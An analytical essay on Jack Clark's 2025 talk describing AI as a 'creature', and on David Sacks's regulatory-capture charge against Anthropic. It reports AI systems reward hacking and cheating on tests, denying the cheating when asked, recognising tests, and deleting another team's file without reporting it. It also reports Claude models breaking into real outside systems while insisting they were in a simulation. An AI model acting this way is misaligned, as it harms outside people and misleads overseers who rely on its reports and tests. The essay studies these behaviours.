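# Jack Clark's 2025 essay on AI as a "real and mysterious creature"

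## What Clark said at The Curve

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In October 2025 he published the text of a conference talk, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid as well as hopeful. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was stirring up fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the firms it regulates, often by burdening their smaller rivals.

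Clark came to AI through journalism. He is from Brighton, England, and studied the humanities. According to the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, he wrote about supercomputers and neural networks for publications ranging from The Register to BusinessWeek. While reporting for Bloomberg, he printed out research papers and drew graphs of how fast AI was improving at computer vision and Atari games. He recalled in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026) that he saw the start of an exponential curve in them. He joined OpenAI soon after its founding, became its policy director, and later helped to start Anthropic. More than 100,000 people a week read his newsletter, Import AI. He was Anthropic's head of policy when he gave the talk. In 2026 Anthropic made him Head of Public Benefit, in charge of the Anthropic Institute,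 an in-house research group.

The Curve is a yearly conference in Berkeley, California, where AI researchers meet officials, journalists, investors and critics. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) announced the second edition for 3–5 October, with a planned attendance of 250. About 350 people came, according to the institute's *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), including the president of the American Federation of Teachers and an editor from the right-wing programme War Room.

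Attendees disagreed about plenty, but nearly all agreed that AI mattered. In *Bending the Curve* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz describes a board on which they pinned AI's place on a scale of technological upheaval. Most put it level with the rise of the human species. Only one pin sat in the range of electricity and the internet, and the person who set up the board later admitted placing it there as an example. Clark gave the last talk, on Sunday 5 October, to a sympathetic audience. He published the text in Import AI on 13 October. In his post announcing it, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic co-founder warns that you should be afraid of AI* (2025), he wrote that the world would bend around AI as things bend around a black hole.

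### The argument

Clark began by recalling that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom and feared they were creatures who meant him harm. The fear ended when he turned on the light and saw clothes on a chair, or a lampshade. In 2025, he said, humanity is the child, but when it turns on the light it finds real creatures, in the form of today's AI systems and those to come. He added that many people want the light off again, and that some, whom he did not name, are spending a great deal of money to persuade the public that AI is just a tool and that no "hard takeoff" (a sudden, runaway rise in capability) is coming.

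Clark uses the word "creature" because of how these systems are produced. The developers of a large language model choose the data, the structure of the network and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model scores well. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand. Clark calls this growing rather than making, and compares it to putting a scaffold in the ground and having something grow from it that is too complex for you to have designed. He says that when developers test each larger system, they find more skill at economically useful work and more signs that the system recognizes what it is.

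Clark illustrates the second finding with a hammer factory, where one day a hammer comes off the line and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" The joke is about what researchers call situational awareness, a model's ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is an AI or that someone is testing it. The term does not imply consciousness or the curiosity that the hammer shows, since a model can recognize that it is being tested without being curious. Clark was referring to the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before.

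Some readers thought this was mystification. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2025), the journalist Mathew Ingram quotes an X user who objected that language models do what their designers built them to do, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The user added that nobody calls air travel or the stock market mystical just because no single person can predict it. I think the stock market is an odd example, since by choosing it the user concedes the unpredictability.

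[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and in the first person. It should read: "The stock market is an odd example to choose, since it concedes the unpredictability."]

The phrase "built them to do" also describes only the training goal. Clark says nobody fully understands what a model has learned in order to meet that goal. The complaint is stronger as an objection to his vocabulary.

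He also uses "optimist" in an unusual way. The word usually describes someone who expects a technology to do good. Clark calls people pessimists if they think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, is impossible, and optimists if they think that people can build it, that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it might arrive soon. This kind of optimism is a forecast about capability, not about whether the results will be good, so a person can be both optimistic and frightened, and the title of the talk is not contradictory.

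Clark describes himself as a convert. In March 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), that he had consistently underestimated what more computing power would do. Even so, he expected the American economy to be growing by only 3 to 5 percent a year in a decade, rather than the 20 or 30 percent Cowen often heard, because AI keeps running into trouble in the physical world. At The Curve he said he saw no technical obstacles ahead, and pointed to the tens of billions of dollars that the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models had spent on infrastructure that year. That spending shows that the companies believe the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right.

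He is also hopeful about alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. His hope is compatible with his fear because he says success isn't certain. In his experience, smarter systems develop more complicated goals and behave strangely when those goals don't fit what people want. He has a friend who, during manic episodes, announces plans to work in Antarctica or sell everything and drive out of state. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but says a chatbot would tell him he was absolutely right. Clark also recalls a game-playing boat that engaged in reward hacking (scoring well on the training measure without doing what its designers wanted the measure to capture). He worries that AI has begun to help build its successors.

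### What "creature" asserts

Someone in the audience asked whether any of this depended on AI being sentient. Clark answered at the top of the published text that it does not. Whether a model is imitating a person or has some awareness of its own, something complex is happening inside it that its makers can't fully explain or predict, and he finds that frightening enough. On sentience itself, he had told Cowen that present systems were conscious only in the way a tongue without a brain might be, though he thought they were heading towards consciousness.

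Clark's disclaimer is in tension with his claim that AI is "increasingly self-aware" and "therefore" will surely come to think, independently of people, about how it might want to be designed. If "self-aware" means situational awareness, the "therefore" doesn't follow, because a system can use facts about itself without having wishes about itself. If it means more than that, the argument does depend on what is inside the machine. In the next lines, he retreats to a weaker but defensible claim, saying that AI does nothing of the kind today and that he cannot rule it out.

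Clark's literal claim in calling AI a "creature" is that AI systems are complex, partly unpredictable and not fully understood, which is also true of a hurricane. The word also suggests life, a will and perhaps malice. Clark's imagery strengthens that suggestion, since the pile of clothes starts to move and he is sure that it is "coming to life". Malice appears only in the child's imagination, and the adult Clark talks of making peace with the creature and taming it. But an audience that hears a bedtime story about monsters will take away more than the literal claim.

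He had made the point more drily that April, without the imagery of monsters. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Clark imagined Ford listing "car as an adversary" among its long-term research problems and explaining that it could not rule out a car deciding to run people over. The comparison conveys how strange AI companies' worries are by the standards of other industries.

### "Guaranteed to lose"

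Clark's boldest claim is that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", and that seeing it for what it is offers the only chance of winning. Whether this is true depends on both what AI turns out to be and what people believe.

| | AI is a creature in Clark's sense | AI is a tool that people can control |
|---|---|---|
| People treat it as a creature | A chance to understand and tame it | False alarm: slower progress, wasted precautions, less trust in the next warning |
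| People treat it as a tool | "Guaranteed to lose" | The benefits, at the ordinary cost of managing a technology |

Clark discusses only the left-hand column, where the creature is real. He shows that disbelief is dangerous in that case, but this doesn't support the assumption that the creature is real. Even within that column, "guaranteed" is too strong, because people can take precautions against things they regard as tools. Clark said as much within days in his reply to Sacks, reproduced in Zvi's *AI #138 Part 2*, when he compared transparency rules for AI to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* likewise treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy. A narrower version of Clark's claim still holds. If a system can recognise a test, people who think of it as an ordinary product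 may trust test results that they shouldn't.

The missing cost matters because it determines how much evidence a precaution needs. Let *p* be the probability that Clark is right about AI, *L* the loss that the precaution would then avert, and *C* its cost if he is wrong. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. If *L* is ten times *C*, *p* must be above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The higher the cost relative to the loss averted, the more likely it must be that Clark is right.

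Clark knew about *C*. Seven months earlier, in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), he had listed "regretful actions" that would look like mistakes if powerful AI came later than he feared, but he mentioned none of them in the talk. He wrote that extreme security at AI companies would make life miserable for their staff and slow the technology down. Mandatory third-party testing before release would be "extremely costly" and might provoke a backlash. Loud warnings about dangers that never arrived would make the speaker seem alarmist and lead the public to ignore later warnings.

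Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, raised the same worry after the essay came out. He wrote that someone in 1997 could have studied how Google's search algorithm might help people make bioweapons and declared it a threat to mankind. Zvi replied that practically nobody raised such alarms about search, whereas many people have raised them about AI, some long before it worked. That difference is a reason to raise *p*, but it doesn't reduce the harm a false alarm would do.

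### What he asked for

The requests themselves were modest. Clark told an audience of insiders to spend less time persuading people of particular disaster scenarios and more time listening, to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders among others. One of his wife's relatives, a schoolteacher, had told him about a nightmare of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming with nothing to be done. He thought that many people were having dreams like it, and that the public deserved a vote. People should turn their anxieties into demands on companies like his:

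- on employment, "force us to share economic data";
- on mental health and child safety, force the companies to monitor for harm on their platforms and share the data;
- on misaligned AI systems, force them to publish details.

All three are forms of disclosure, and the second also involves some monitoring. Clark did not propose licensing AI development or pausing it, and he left out the mandatory testing he had called costly in March. He had earlier reckoned that measures like these cost little if the alarm proves false, so they need far less justification than his language of creatures and guaranteed defeat suggests.

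He did not say who should do the forcing. California had already taken a step with SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported and that requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety protocols. In his reply to Sacks, Clark said he would rather see the federal government handle transparency, which bears on whether federal law should override state laws (preemption). He also told the conference that there would surely be some crisis, and that a public crisis gives policymakers cover for "more ambitious things", which he didn't specify.

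## The evidence for calling AI a creature

Clark cited an old experiment with a boat, a new model that could detect when it was being tested, and the growing use of AI to build AI. All of this evidence is real, and a year of further research has strengthened some of it. But he contrasts the creature only with "a simple and predictable machine", while his critics mostly have in mind a machine that is complicated and hard to predict. Strange behaviour supports calling AI a creature only if a complicated machine would not behave just as strangely.

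### The boat

Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They were using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher score, or reward. People understand the game, CoastRunners, as a boat race, but it gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect racing performance well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

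The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Simplified arithmetic shows why circling scored more than racing. Suppose every target is worth the same and finishing the race earns no points. The course has *N* targets, and each circle of the lagoon takes *t* seconds and hits three. In a game of *T* seconds, circling hits 3*T*/*t* targets, while racing hits at most *N*. With invented numbers, if a circle takes 12 seconds, the game lasts two minutes and the course has 20 targets, circling gets 30 hits and racing gets at most 20.

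In the talk, Clark attributed a will to the boat that isn't needed to explain its behavior. He said that the boat burned itself in order to hit the high-scoring target again, and that it was "willing" to keep doing so. In the 2016 post, the fires are a mishap, and the boat scores well despite them.

Clark then said that nothing separates the boat from a language model whose reward merely correlates with being helpful. He has a good case about how the training goes wrong. Developers often train for helpfulness on people's ratings of answers, which, like the boat's score, are a stand-in for what the developers want. In the same issue of Import AI, Clark summarized a study by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as higher in quality. A model trained on such ratings would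 earn points for flattery much as the boat earned points for circling. Yet human feedback was one of the remedies that Clark and Amodei had proposed in 2016, when they thought a very small amount of it might have kept the boat from circling.

The comparison fails because the boat's program had no information about OpenAI or what anyone there wanted, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of text about AI developers and how they train models. It can therefore work out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from scoring well without any notion of a grader, as the boat did.

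Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, therefore set up a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

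| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later snapshot had broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. It became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded, and it often made this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Cheating also seems to be linked to reward-seeking. The researchers examined a version of another OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

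These snapshots can't show how the released o3 behaves, and the upward trend appeared on only some tasks. Even so, they suggest that Clark's comparison was too reassuring. Better scoring would have made the boat go round the course. A reward-seeking model would also do well under better scoring, but its good behaviour wouldn't show what it might do without a grader.

Released models vary widely in how often they cheat. For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the security startup ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's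 Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. This spread suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, as one would expect of a machine.

AI models behaved less well in cybersecurity exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat, an instruction that could not have been given to the boat in Clark's essay. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned, and some of the cheating moved from searching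 the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

### A model that notices the test

Clark's second piece of evidence came from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Anthropic ran most of the tests, and UK AISI and Apollo Research ran others before release. In one exchange the model wrote, "I think you're testing me." It made such remarks in about 13 percent of transcripts from automated audits, in which another AI model plays the user in invented situations. Anthropic concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic. Clark compared the model to a pile of clothes in a dark room and said he was sure it was coming to life.

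Anthropic's conclusion requires fewer assumptions than calling the model a creature. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public web text up to July 2025, by which time people had written a good deal about testing AI, and contrived scenarios resemble one another. The model voiced suspicion in 13 percent of the transcripts, but every transcript was a test, so the figure can't show whether the model could tell a test from real use. A model that voiced suspicion at random in 13 percent of all its conversations would have produced the same number. The figure also excludes any recognition that the model didn't express in its answers.

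The finding still matters for safety, because some of the "substantially improved safety profile" that Anthropic reported may reflect good behaviour that occurs only during tests.

A year after Sonnet 4.5 had recognized tests as tests, Anthropic reported that another model had mistaken the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying of the models, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

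Anthropic's researchers then reran the Mythos 5 case from chosen points, changing the evidence about whether the system was real. Clearer evidence that it was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did little to change its actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the preceding transcript, and those copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task distorted its judgment. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and could not trace it to a single cause in training.

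The incidents support Clark's view that these systems are hard to predict. Anthropic's testing before release did not indicate behaviour this serious, and one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's reasoning. The incidents don't support his claim that self-recognition grows as the systems grow. Anthropic found that the models' judgement was skewed towards whatever let the task continue, but it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

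Models' ability to recognize tests also makes it hard to establish whether they have improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. In a separate incident, which UK AISI reported and Anthropic reviewed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models did better in follow-up work, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or recognition of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

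### AI that works on its successor

Clark's third piece of evidence was AI's growing role in its own development. About four years before the talk, he said, AI had been "useless for AI development". A couple of years later it sped up programmers slightly, and by October 2025 it was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". He said this was not yet self-improving AI, and asked where things would stand in one or two years.

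Anthropic's own evidence on this point was weak. METR (2026), an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

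OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. It includes a chart of how coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) were changing its researchers' daily work. Willison (2026) considered the chart the best illustration that these agents took off at the company in 2026. The account is self-reported, and heavier use of agents doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

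Clark was right that researchers increasingly use AI to develop AI, but this is his weakest evidence that AI is a creature. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without anyone concluding that the computers had preferences. Researchers' growing use of coding agents can't show whether the agents will ever have the wishes about their own design that Clark expects.

The acceleration makes the cheating more serious. Programming tasks often come with automatic checks, which reward-hacking models exploit. Unlike a shortcut in a video game, which harms nobody, a shortcut in the code that trains the next model could carry over into that model.

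Alarm about the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its account. Pachocki's essay, which Willison mentioned in the same post, is titled "An Alien Mind".

### Other ways to describe the same systems

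Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of language. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They deny that AI is an agent in determining its own future, and they say that keeping control of it won't require a technical breakthrough.

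The 2026 incidents give some support to the view that ordinary engineering can control AI. Anthropic believes that the four break-ins would not have happened if its partner's test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and cutting off a network is ordinary engineering. But Anthropic adds that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail, and it describes how to achieve that as unsettled science. The dispute is over whether ordinary controls are enough for a system whose written reasoning can persuade a monitor not to raise the alarm. One such failure weakens the assurance that control won't need a breakthrough, but it doesn't prove that a breakthrough is necessary.

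Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is currently neither accurate nor useful to view AI as a humanlike intelligence. The X user whom Ingram quoted made a similar complaint about Clark's essay. Anthropic unintentionally provided the best example for this view. In July 2026 it reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By using this humanlike language, Anthropic treated the model's stated reason as an explanation of its behaviour. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

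The research would be hard to describe without such words, and Højmark and colleagues show how to use them more carefully. They refer to a model's "beliefs" about its grader, but they change those beliefs by experiment and measure only how the model's behavior changes. No comparable measurement supports Clark's phrase "coming to life."

Another view is that a language model plays a character. It first learns to continue text that people have written, and later training teaches it to play one role, the helpful assistant. On this view, the model produces "I think you're testing me" because a clever AI character would say that at that point in the story. Clark allows for this possibility in his disclaimer about sentience, where he calls it "odd larping" (live-action role-play). The disclaimer is a fair reply because a break-in harms its victims whether or not the model was playing a part.

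The character view does explain how readily cheating spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none. A system that picks up its role from the text in front of it would behave this way. The o3 results are harder to explain as imitation, because the gap widened from 16 to 78 points during reinforcement learning, when OpenAI was rewarding the model for results.

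Most of these findings fit a creature and a complicated machine equally well. The boat shows that even a small program can surprise its makers. Cheating, test recognition and faster research rule out the simple, predictable machine that Clark offered as the alternative, but a complicated machine could do all three. If "creature" means something more, the obvious meaning is a system with its own aims, which it keeps between tasks and pursues even when doing so lowers its score. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in the incidents it studied, which is evidence against such aims in those cases.

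Reward-seeking comes closest to evidence that could show whether "machine" or "creature" is the better description. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek a grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The first would make it a machine with a badly chosen target, like the boat, while the second would make "creature" a fair word for it. Their method can't distinguish these cases, because in both, as long as a grader is present, the model does what it predicts the grader will reward.

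## David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published his talk, David Sacks responded on X. Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Craft Ventures, was advising the White House as a temporary government employee. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

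Clark replied on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing", since Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. He wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he thought nuclear power had faced.

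Other people in the industry took sides, often in line with their financial interests. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks accused Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

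On 21 October Dario Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed points of agreement with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract and Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers.

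Sacks claimed that Anthropic's fear is a tactic, that Anthropic is the main cause of state AI laws, and that those laws hurt startups to Anthropic's advantage. The evidence is quite different for each claim.

### Whether the fear is real

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, wrote that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" when they worry about AI. That is an experienced journalist's impression, but the dates are better evidence. Clark and Amodei described the misbehaving boat in 2016, years before the founding of Anthropic, the business their worry supposedly serves.

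Decisions that involve a sacrifice are also informative, because a company that was only pretending would try to avoid them. Amodei listed several in an October 2026 reply, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. They included strict safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal through these decisions but thinks that circumstances forced some of them. Amodei also listed support for SB 53, but that can't count as evidence here because the question is whether that support was self-serving.

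A critic can grant all of this and drop the accusation of "fear-mongering", but still maintain the charge of "regulatory capture". A law can shut out competitors even if the people who lobbied for it were sincere, and people find it easy to believe in dangers whose remedy suits them. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, agrees that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but says the company benefits from framing safety as a problem. He separately objects to the company building AI at all.

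Sacks also has an interest in the industry, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't make them false. In July 2025 Craft Ventures funded Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Gizmodo points out that the announcement mentioned Sacks's White House job.

### Who was behind the state laws

"Principally responsible" is the weakest part of the charge. By July 2025 the states already had nearly 100 AI laws and nearly 1,000 more proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Most had nothing to do with the catastrophic risks Clark talks about.

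Those figures come from a dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all. Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. They later softened the ban so that only states that refrained from regulating AI would receive certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Amodei opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times essay of 5 June, he described an internal test of Anthropic's newest model and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In his later statement, he said he opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative.

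On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Anthropic can hardly have produced that majority. Governors from both parties had criticised the measure for weeks, and Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell sponsored the amendment together. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell gives robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples of what states should be free to regulate, and people can support a law against robocalls without sharing Clark's view of AI as a creature.

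Anthropic mattered to SB 53 but didn't start it. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill names three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) recounts that the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic at first opposed SB 1047, which a company orchestrating a regulatory frenzy would presumably have welcomed.

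However, Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei has since claimed more credit than his defenders gave him in 2025. In his October 2026 reply he wrote, "We played a key role in SB53 (and other state laws)", and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version. He was defending Anthropic's safety record, so he had reason to emphasize its role. Still, his statement weighs against Gizmodo's view that there is little evidence against Anthropic on this point. Sacks had noticed Anthropic's real influence on one important law, but he overgeneralized from it to a thousand bills.

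The claim nevertheless appeared in a draft executive order. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a passage blaming "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting laws in states such as California and Colorado. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* dates the leaked draft to 19 November, five weeks after Sacks's post.

### What SB 53 costs a smaller company

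Regulation can protect a large company even when the same rules apply to everyone, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Writing a safety plan and paying lawyers to check it costs roughly as much for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million. The large company spreads that cost over more revenue, so it can afford to support a rule that would badly hurt a smaller rival. If the rival gives up or never starts, the large company has gained from being regulated.

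Suppose, purely as an illustration, that complying with a law costs $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue without an exemption | Share with an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion (Anthropic's rate in October 2025) | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | None |

The exemption relieves only the smallest company. A competitor just above the threshold still gives up a share of its revenue about 14 times as large as Anthropic's. The gap widens as Anthropic grows. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, and $5 million is less than 0.01 percent of that.

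So the mechanism is real, and a revenue threshold doesn't eliminate it. How much it matters depends on what the law requires. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It places most of its requirements on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

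| Duty under SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Smaller frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
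| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No |

Amodei's claim that the law applies only to "the very largest AI companies" is therefore not quite right. But the law's duties for smaller developers are light, and few startups will ever have them. A startup that builds its product on Claude isn't a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself uses for training.

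SB 53 also doesn't require developers to get a licence from California to train or release a model. Licensing is the obvious way to keep newcomers out of an industry. The companies that must publish frameworks include OpenAI, Google and Meta, which are all well established. OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it".

Two passages in the law's preamble support Sacks's case. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 required something Anthropic was already doing, and any new cost falls on competitors that had done less. The legislature also noted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed", so a founder could reasonably worry that the exemption won't last. But that worry is about a later law, and Sacks said the damage was already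 happening.

Amodei's defence on this point is weaker than the one the text of the law provides. He argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. But a company that wants more customers can still want fewer competitors, and most of the startups that buy Claude would not train a rival to it.

### One law or fifty

A better objection is that fifty state laws cost more than one, even if each is mild. If every state required its own separate $5 million of work, the total would be $250 million, which is 3.6 percent of $7 billion in revenue and half of $500 million. Sacks has argued that such a "patchwork" would stifle American companies and help China. Trump made the same argument in November 2025, demanding "one Federal Standard", and his order the following month sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" (WLF 2026).

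The $250 million is a worst case. A company can reuse most of one state's safety plan in another if the requirements are similar, and SB 53 prevents some duplication. It lets a developer satisfy the law's incident-reporting rule by meeting an equivalent federal standard that California has designated, and it bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. In October 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) named three state laws aimed at frontier AI: SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315.

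Anthropic accepts the objection in principle. Amodei wrote that a uniform federal approach was better than a patchwork of state laws, and Clark said much the same to Bloomberg. They disagree with Sacks about timing. The moratorium would have removed the state laws before Congress passed a federal one, which might never have happened. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

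### The charge in 2026

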